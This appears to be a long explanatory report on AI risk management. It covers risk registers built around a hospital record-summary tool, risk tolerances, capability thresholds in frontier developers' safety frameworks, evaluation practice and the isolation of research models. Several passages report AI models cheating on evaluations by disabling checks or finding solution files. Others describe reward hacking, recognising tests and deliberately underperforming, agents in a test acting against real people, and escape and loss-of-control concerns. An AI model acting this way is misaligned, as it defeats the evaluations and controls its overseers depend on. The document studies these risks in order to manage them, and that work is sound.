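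The hospital should also consider uses it does not intend. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes it a high priority to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses. A doctor might paste the summary into a referral letter without reading it. An administrator might use it to settle an insurance query, a use nobody tested. A curious employee might ask for a summary of a neighbour's record.

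Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Standards also give little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system built from several suppliers' parts. For the hospital, a sensible boundary includes the doctor who acts on the summary, because a false sentence causes harm only when someone relies on it.

### Starting from a list

The hospital can then go through the twelve risks and ask how each could happen in its own setting. Confabulation, privacy, bias and over-reliance are clearly relevant to a tool that only summarises records, but weapons information hardly is.

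An organisation looking for risks will rarely find one published list enough. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from existing lists into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The average list covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Risks from several AI systems interacting, for example, appear in only 7% of the lists. About 62% of the entries concern harm after deployment and 13% harm before it, so an organisation worried about internal deployment will find fewer relevant entries.

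The same word can also mean different things in different lists. In one, "privacy" refers to a model leaking its training data, and in another it refers to freedom from government surveillance. An organisation that ticks off "privacy" may have considered only one of these meanings.

Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. A checklist is a good way to catch forgotten topics, but their repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. Public databases of AI incidents are a useful supplement because they show what has already gone wrong in similar systems.

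### Tracing how a cause leads to harm

The hospital cannot tell what to prevent from an entry that reads only "confabulation". The entry needs a scenario that links a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as building such scenarios and then estimating their likelihood and severity. They point out that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. For example, a model's ability to explain how to grow a virus leads to harm only if someone has the intention, materials and skill to use the explanation.

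Older industries have several techniques for building scenarios. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes, while event tree analysis starts from one event and follows its possible outcomes.

Suppose a patient has severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, and the summary calls it moderate. A fault tree starts with the harm, which here is a delay in treatment. For the summary to cause this delay, it must be wrong, the doctor must miss the mistake, and nobody else must correct it in time. Preventing any one of these conditions prevents the summary from causing the delay.

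An event tree starts with the error, the word "moderate" in the summary. If the doctor opens the cardiologist's note, the error does no harm. If not, the doctor may still refer the patient for another reason, or may send the patient home with a routine appointment. In the last case, a colleague may notice the mistake at the next visit, or the patient may get worse first.

A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards along the lines between them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and work out how each could fail. They use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find unsafe interactions, including those that occur when every part works as designed. STPA suits over-reliance well, because doctors may stop checking summaries that are nearly always right. When the scenario involves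 an attacker, risk modelling is called threat modelling, which software teams already practise.

Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios for advanced AI tend to concentrate on one domain, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path from hazard to harm. The missing part often matters most. For example, a developer can measure whether a model answers questions about computer security correctly, but that result alone doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed with the model's help.

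### Looking for risks on no list

Lists contain only risks that somebody has already thought of. To find others, an organisation can use open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a system without being limited to set categories of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for offering only ordinary red-teaming, in which testers looked for "harmful, biased, or disallowed outputs", categories fixed in advance. The review recommends a process that can find new areas of risk as well as changes within known ones. For example, a model that can take in much longer texts may learn a dangerous task from examples in its prompt.

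This freedom matters because testers following a plan limited to code security would have missed emergent misalignment, which appeared in the model's answers on other subjects.

The hospital could recruit doctors, nurses, patients and security specialists who did not build the system, give them the complete system with all its tools, and ask them to report anything surprising. It could also hold role-playing exercises and deliberately break parts of the system, two methods that NIST suggests. For instance, a tester might remove half the notes from a record and see whether the summary mentions the gap. The team would then group the reports, trace how each problem could cause harm, and add the plausible risks to the register.

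Letting experts comment freely can reveal problems that their ratings miss. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UC San Diego Health in which ten physicians tested a record-summary tool in August and September 2024. On the supplier's structured feedback form, the physicians marked 133 of 208 summaries as positive. They also wrote comments on 147 summaries, sometimes criticising ones they had marked as positive. Only 5 comments reported false information, while 46 reported missing information. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

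NIST's twelve risks do not include omission, and the definition of confabulation covers only what a system produces. A hospital that worked from that list alone could overlook omissions, which are the more common error. The exact numbers will have changed since the trial, which used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, including the summary. One physician complained that the tool could read just two notes.

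As with any red-teaming, the hospital should record who took part, what access they had and how long they spent. Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks even if nobody can measure them yet.

### A complete register entry

The hospital can now write an entry for confabulation. It needs evidence on how often summaries contain serious false statements, how often doctors catch them, and how often the ones they miss harm patients.

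The best evidence on the error rate comes from a related task, writing notes from transcripts of consultations. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 combinations of prompts and workflows on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences in the resulting 450 notes. They found unsupported statements in 191 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also left out 286 major pieces of information, which supports giving omissions their own entry.

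Small changes to the system had a large effect on the number of major false statements. After the researchers revised one prompt, the number fell from 4 to 1 in 25 notes. A version in which the model extracted the facts before writing the note produced 25 major false statements, even though that step sounds safer. The entry should therefore name the exact model, prompt and workflow.

Notes written by clinicians also contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that they average at least one error and four omissions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. The hospital should still record the whole risk from AI summaries, but it also needs to know whether going back to summaries written by clinicians would reduce it.

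Doctors' checks are an imperfect safeguard. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used generative AI for clinical documents. These users said they checked about 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, but the least experienced physician left it in.

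Readers may also follow a wrong suggestion against their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

Evidence on actual harm is scarce. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed risks to patient safety. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the average error had little potential for harm, so the hospital might guess that 1 in 100 uncorrected major errors harms a patient.

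Suppose the hospital produces 200 summaries a day and 1 in 25 contains a major false statement, the rate from the revised prompt. That gives 8 such summaries a day. If nobody checked them and 1 in 100 led to harm, about 29 patients a year would suffer harm:

8 × 0.01 × 365 ≈ 29

If doctors check 70% of summaries and catch five errors in six when they do, they remove about 58% of the errors. The residual risk is then about 12 patients a year:

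29 × (1 − 0.7 × 5/6) ≈ 12

These numbers are very uncertain. One error in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 20%, and that uncertainty alone means the figure of 29 could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 150. The hospital can still use the calculation to decide what to measure. Before launch, it should check several hundred of its own summaries against the original notes.

| Field | Entry |
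|---|---|
| Risk | A doctor acts on a false statement in an AI summary of a patient's record |
| System and scope | Summaries for emergency doctors; named versions of the model, prompt and workflow; referral letters excluded |
| Cause | The model alters or invents a detail, and the doctor trusts the fluent text |
| Path to harm | The notes say "severe" stenosis; the summary says "moderate"; the doctor does not open the notes; the patient gets treatment too late |
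| Who may suffer harm | Patients, especially those with long or complicated records |
| Severity | From an unnecessary test to death |
| Inherent risk | About 29 patients harmed a year |
| Current safeguard | Doctors check summaries against the notes |
| Residual risk | About 12 patients harmed a year |
| Confidence | Low: the error rate comes from 25 notes on a related task, and the chance of harm is a guess |
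| Further safeguards | Link each statement to its source; use ordinary code to copy allergies and medicines directly from the record |
| Owner | Medical director |
| How the hospital found it | Published list, then a trial with doctors from outside the project |
| Assumptions | 200 summaries a day; doctors check 70% and catch five errors in six |
| Related entries | Omissions; over-reliance; unequal accuracy between patient groups |
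| Next review | After the pre-launch check, any change of version or any incident |
| Change history | Version 1: first estimate, before any local test |

The stenosis example comes from the San Diego trial, where a physician commented that the summary had changed "severe" to "moderate". (The article's discussion reverses the two words.) If the hospital records the scope, assumptions, method and changes, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend, a later reviewer can see why it believed its estimate and when the estimate stopped being valid.

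Omissions need a separate entry because they cause harm in a different way and call for different safeguards. A doctor can check a false statement against its source, but *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, explains that spotting an omission requires noticing what is absent. Links to sources won't help with information the summary never mentions.

### Twelve risks or four

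Developers of the most capable models usually track a much shorter list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers four risks of severe harm. Severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sorts most of these risks into tiers by what a model can do.

| Severe risk | What it covers | Closest risk on NIST's list |
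|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Making large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or more damaging | Information security |
| CBRN weapons | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons easier or more damaging | CBRN information or capabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour strategically, for example to interfere in an election | Information integrity, in part |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | None |

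A short list lets a developer concentrate on severe harms, which may be impossible to reverse. Testing for them takes scarce specialists and close access to the model, which a hospital or shop does not have. If a developer spread the same effort over every possible harm, it might examine none of them well. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects that the previous edition had covered. They argue that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other assessments deal with the broader concerns.

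However, a short list can miss common harms that add up. Suppose false summaries cause one death a year at each of 1,000 hospitals. That is 1,000 deaths a year, but no single incident comes near 50 deaths, and confabulation is not one of the four risks. Discrimination in hiring may affect millions of people without any one dramatic event. A developer may also track a risk without being able to assess it well. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

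NIST's broader list matches the risks most deployers face. Its main weakness is omitting more speculative risks, such as loss of control. It also doesn't rank its twelve risks, which include both environmental impacts and weapons of mass destruction, so an organisation that gives them all equal attention will give too little to the worst. A developer needs both lists, but a hospital can usually begin with the broader one and ask its supplier for evidence on the severe risks.

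Any list of risks also goes out of date. In 2024 NIST cited research in which the language models of the time gave "minimal assistance" with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests before release left open the possibility that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI has likewise treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. These decisions do not prove that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, but they make the 2024 finding unsafe to rely on. A developer whose risk register still rates the biological risk as minimal because of that finding should reassess it.

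## Estimating risk and setting limits

The hospital's register entry lists the residual risk from false statements as about 12 harmed patients a year. To decide whether to launch the tool, the medical director also needs a limit, preferably one the hospital chose before seeing the test results, and a rule for what happens if the tool exceeds it.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule. The framework is written for developers of the most capable models and draws on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, but it works for a hospital too. The organisation first states its risk tolerance. It then chooses two measurable proxies: a key risk indicator for the level of risk and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work. For each level of the risk indicator, it calculates what level the control indicator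 must reach to keep the risk within the tolerance. If the safeguards cannot reach that level, work stops until they can.

### Stating a tolerance

Campos and colleagues prefer a risk tolerance that gives numbers for both the probability and severity of harm within a fixed period. When severity is hard to measure, an organisation can describe the harmful event in words and limit only its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

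Aviation has a much stricter limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of non-stop flight. A failure is catastrophic if it prevents continued safe flight and landing. The regulator set this limit, not airlines or manufacturers. Campos and colleagues think regulators should eventually set limits for AI too, through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to consult the public, publish their own limits and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

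### Turning a tolerance into two indicators

Suppose a group of hospitals uses the summary tool 200,000 times a year. Serious errors appear in 0.5% of summaries, and clinicians miss 10% of those errors. They therefore act on 100 serious errors a year:

200,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 100

The group has set its tolerance at 20. Its key risk indicator is the share of summaries with a serious error, and its key control indicator is the share of those errors that clinicians miss. To meet the tolerance, the group can reduce the miss rate from 10% to 2%, or reduce the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. It can also reduce both rates by smaller amounts, as long as their product is no more than 1 in 10,000.

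| Summaries with a serious error | Serious errors a year | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 10% |
| 0.25% | 500 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1% |

Each row is an "if-then" rule, such as "if the error rate reaches 0.25%, then clinicians must miss no more than 4% of errors." Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third.

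The table holds only for 200,000 summaries a year. If use doubles and both rates stay the same, the number of errors that clinicians act on doubles too, so the group must also track how often people use the tool.

The two rates may also affect each other. If the tool improves until only 0.1% of summaries contain a serious error, clinicians may trust it more and check less. If their miss rate then rose to 25%, they would act on 50 errors a year, and the group would still be over its limit. The group should therefore measure both rates again after any change to either.

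The number of errors that clinicians act on is only a proxy for harm. The hospital guessed in its register entry that 1 in 100 uncorrected errors harms a patient. At that rate, a tolerance of 20 errors a year means about one harmed patient every five years. If the true rate is 1 in 10, the same tolerance means two harmed patients a year. The group should state its tolerance in harmed patients and recalculate the table as it learns more.

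### Proving that the system is within the limit

The group can use the 3/n bound for a test with no failures to work out how much checking it needs. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 2%, the group could plant about 150 known errors in test summaries, and clinicians would have to catch them all. The second test takes less work, but clinicians who know about it will probably check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

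A measured error rate exactly at the limit is not enough, because the true rate could be higher. If reviewers find 3 serious errors in 3,000 summaries, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.26%. If the true rate were 0.26%, clinicians who miss 10% of errors would act on about 52 a year, more than the tolerance of 20.

### When the safeguards are not good enough

Suppose better training and links to the original notes reduce the miss rate to 5% but no lower. With an error rate of 0.5%, clinicians would act on 50 errors a year, so the group should not launch the tool as planned. It could limit the tool to 80,000 summaries a year, which would bring the number back to 20. It could also raise its tolerance to 50, but someone with the authority to accept the extra risk should make that decision openly.

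Campos and colleagues would have developers halt development as well as release, because a model could escape its developer's control during training. They recommend doing most of the risk management before the final training run, because some safeguards take a long time to build and the pressure to release a model grows once it exists.

Not all published policies include a firm rule for stopping development. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 developers' policies in an earlier edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates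 what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay development if three conditions all hold: it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model; it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

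Anthropic's argument is worth taking seriously because a dangerous model from any developer could harm everyone. However, it also makes Anthropic's stopping point depend on its competitors, so the limit may not hold when competition is fiercest.

### Capability thresholds for severe risks

A hospital can count errors in summaries, but a developer cannot wait to count catastrophic cyberattacks. Campos and colleagues therefore treat a model's capabilities as the most important risk indicator for developers. They give a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The developer must then protect the model to security level 3, on a published scale of protection against theft, to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. (Their sentence reads "below $500M", evidently a slip.)

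The score of 60% in this example is a capability threshold, the point at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. The tolerance is the 1% chance of $500 million in damage. A model can cross the threshold and stay within the tolerance if its safeguards are good enough.

To choose the score, the developer needs a risk model that connects test tasks with real attacks. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts might be asked which task a model must complete before it raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that linking capabilities to risk in this way remains difficult.

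OpenAI sets tiers for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Cyber offence has three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers help no better than public sources, or gives material help with attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
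| 3 | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out a new kind of attack after receiving only a broad goal |

OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but the definitions rely on words such as "substantial", "reasonably" and "many", so two careful teams could put the same model in different tiers. A tier also describes only what a model can do. To estimate the risk, OpenAI must consider how many people would attempt an attack, how often its safeguards would stop them and how much damage the remaining attacks would cause. It says it considers the probability and scale of harm and does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level, but its rules for accepting risk do not give a number for that level.

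Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In some areas it also sets lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Cyber offence has no tracked level and one critical level, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". This definition is closer to an actual risk than OpenAI's tiers, which leave more of the path from capability to harm unexplained, but it is harder to test because no test can measure expected harm directly.

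Google and OpenAI both compare some capabilities with a fixed baseline. For misuse, Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from calling each new model safe because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. However, when Google decides whether to accept the residual risk, it may consider what other companies' public models can already do. If every developer does this, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

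### What a test result shows

When a developer tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the score may understate the model's ability. A model that solves 40 of 100 cybersecurity tasks in a test might solve 60 with better prompts, more attempts or better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Poor elicitation can hide most of an ability, as the eight-token limit in Verma's test did. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its own evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

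Even the lower bound doesn't hold if the model saw the questions in training or cheated, because a high score may then reflect a badly protected test more than real ability. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes, lists several ways models have cheated, including searching the web for answers, disabling checks that their work would fail, and finding solution files that testers left behind.

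Models may behave differently when they detect a test. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model could also deliberately do badly. Even the lowest of OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control covers models that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and subtly underperform when instructed to.

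Some tests stop being useful because models become too good at them. If two models both score 99%, the test cannot show which is more capable or how far either is beyond the threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached this point by its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic based its conclusion about its models' capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A survey of so few people, all at the company that built the models, is weak evidence for a decision this important, though staff who use a model every day may notice things a test misses. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

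A high test score does not prove that a model is dangerous. A model may answer questions about network security well and still fail to carry out an attack that takes many steps. OpenAI uses some quick tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, not to confirm that it has. For closer examination, it uses expert red-teaming and more expensive tests by outside organisations.

### The international institutes' guidance

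NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, brings together institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the UK, the US and Japan. In July 2026 it completed its guidance, the first on best practice that its members have agreed. The guidance is for outside organisations that test models, but much of it is just as useful to developers and deployers.

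NAAIMES advises evaluators to first decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then explain why the chosen tasks measure it. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model's summaries are safe should not rely on the model's score on a medical exam. The network also advises evaluators to repeat runs, have humans check automated grading, fully record the settings, report the uncertainty, and read transcripts for cheating or misunderstandings.

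Evaluators often improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, a mistake the network describes as among the most common and consequential. The score then partly reflects how well they fitted the prompts to those questions. NAAIMES suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for improving the prompts, and 20–30% for the final result.

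The network notes that these percentages are only a starting point, and they could mislead the hospitals. With 400 test records, the final set might contain about 95. Even if reviewers found no serious errors in those 95 summaries, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%, far above the 0.1% that the group may need to show. The group should first work out how many records the final test requires and then set aside others for improving the prompt.

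The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator can therefore follow all of it and still not know what score should stop a release. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the network will turn to agents next. Members had agreed earlier in the year that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but AISI described how to do so as an open question.

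One of the accompanying papers from the network's members comes closer to giving decision rules. According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute advises teams with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform and what results would change it. For the hospitals, a test that could not change the decision to launch would be a poor use of clinicians' time.

### Safety margins

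A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer should act before the score reaches the threshold. Google sets earlier "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

Suppose a developer needs stronger safeguards once a model can score 60% on a test with 200 tasks. Sampling error could hide about 7 percentage points. The developer expects that better prompts and tools could add 10 points, and that further training before the next test could add 8. It should set the alert at 35%:

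60 − 7 − 10 − 8 = 35

If the model scored 38%, the developer could no longer assume that its score would stay below 60% until the next test, though this would not show that the model is dangerous.

The size of the margin is partly a guess. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin as models scaled up, but the company later acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. It could not confidently predict with its methods how models' abilities would grow, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

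When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can assume that the model has, as OpenAI has done. The developer then has to show that the model is safe before treating it as such. False alarms lead to stronger safeguards than necessary, which take work and may block legitimate users such as security researchers. This is usually acceptable when the alternative is releasing a model that could contribute to dozens of deaths, but it becomes harder to justify if weak evidence triggers the rule for every model.

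Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult these decisions can be. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines this as two years of normal progress in one year. If effective computing power (which counts both added computing and better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

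In February 2026, before the current definition of its AI research threshold, Anthropic said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders could not fully check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence its reviewers saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative.

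On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A developer that acts on a forecast has more time to prepare safeguards than one that waits for a clear test result.

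### Harm that has never happened

One objection to numerical limits is that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. The hospitals can count errors and missed errors, but there is no long record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Attackers adapt to safeguards, and new models arrive before anyone has gathered much evidence about the old ones. A figure such as "0.7% a year" may look scientific but rest on little more than a few experts' guesses. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is low and does not set a numerical tolerance.

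Aviation engineers can estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened, without first flying a new aircraft for a billion hours. They use fault trees and event trees to divide a possible disaster into steps, then estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. A hospital can use the same method. It works less well for AI, however, because engineers can test how often a valve sticks, but have no comparable way to measure how often a criminal group will try to misuse a model next year.

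Campos and colleagues reply more generally that developers that refuse to state a risk tolerance still set one through their choice of safeguards, but most outsiders cannot see what it is.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of an incident that causes $1 billion in losses. If the yearly chance without the safeguard is p, the safeguard prevents an average loss of p/2 × $1 billion a year, which is more than it costs whenever p is above 2%. A company that rejects the safeguard as not worth the money is therefore acting as if p is below 2% or as if losses borne by other people do not count, though it may never have written down either assumption.

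Verbal ratings only partly solve the problem. Anthropic's August report describes risks with terms such as "low" and "very unlikely". A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell from these words whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold. But the report sets out its argument claim by claim over 186 pages, so critics can challenge individual assumptions, which a single unexplained number would not allow.

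Campos and colleagues show in their reply that organisations cannot avoid choosing a tolerance, but not that their risk estimates will be accurate. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, and a range is often enough for a decision. If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 0.01% and 0.5%, and the tolerance is 1%, their fiftyfold disagreement doesn't matter because even the highest estimate is within the limit. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the risk may be above the limit, and the developer should add safeguards or hold back the model until the experts can rule that out.

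## Reducing risk and justifying what remains

A developer can add safeguards at many points, from choosing training data to investigating how customers used the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

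A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of safety measures at OpenAI. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends. Isolation restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Classifiers are programs that identify and block dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring means watching for unusual behaviour so that people or software can step in. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages.

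| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train, test and use it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI confines a half-trained model because nobody knows yet how it will behave. The company cannot confine a public product in the same way, so the model's own behaviour has to be much better by release.

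### Choosing data and training behaviour

The earliest safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what a model can learn. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. But its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, because someone who has the missing data can train the model on it. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing material in a prompt. If a developer finds after pre-training that the filter let something through, repeating the work may take months.

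Training for intended behaviour shapes what a model tends to do with its knowledge. Developers first have to decide what behaviour they intend, and many now describe it in a published model specification. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists on writing one and lists eight open problems.

This training can fail because the developer rewards the wrong thing. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. If the grader cannot distinguish real success from faked success, training encourages the model to fake it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on graders that detect unsafe behaviour better, and on training models to be more honest about their actions. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged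 in November that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

### Why risk now arises before release

A model that only answers test questions on its developer's computers can do little harm to outsiders. Current models also write and run code, use tools and work in large groups during training and testing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge during development.

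OpenAI's reasons for strictly controlling research help explain this. Models in research have not finished the safety training and reviews that come before release. Researchers may also use them on a much larger scale than customers do. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. During training, models take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

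Older policies paid some attention to this stage. One edition of METR's comparison, which covered three developers, found that they typically planned to evaluate models during training as well as before and after deployment. But testing a model is different from containing it during the test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity.

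This rule can fail because a model may reach the threshold partway through training, before anyone has tested for it. OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, and it now isolates frontier models throughout research.

AISI called for new technical practices and controls for frontier development. It hopes to work out best practice with developers that could later inform formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements on them. AISI had recently paused its own riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments.

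The agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Restricting that access makes the test safer but less realistic, so the result may understate what a model could do. An evaluator can partly make up for this by building a simulated internet inside the test environment.

### Isolation during research

Isolation limits what a model can reach. OpenAI runs research models in a sandbox, an environment with few permissions. The sandbox runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the work separate from the physical machine, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

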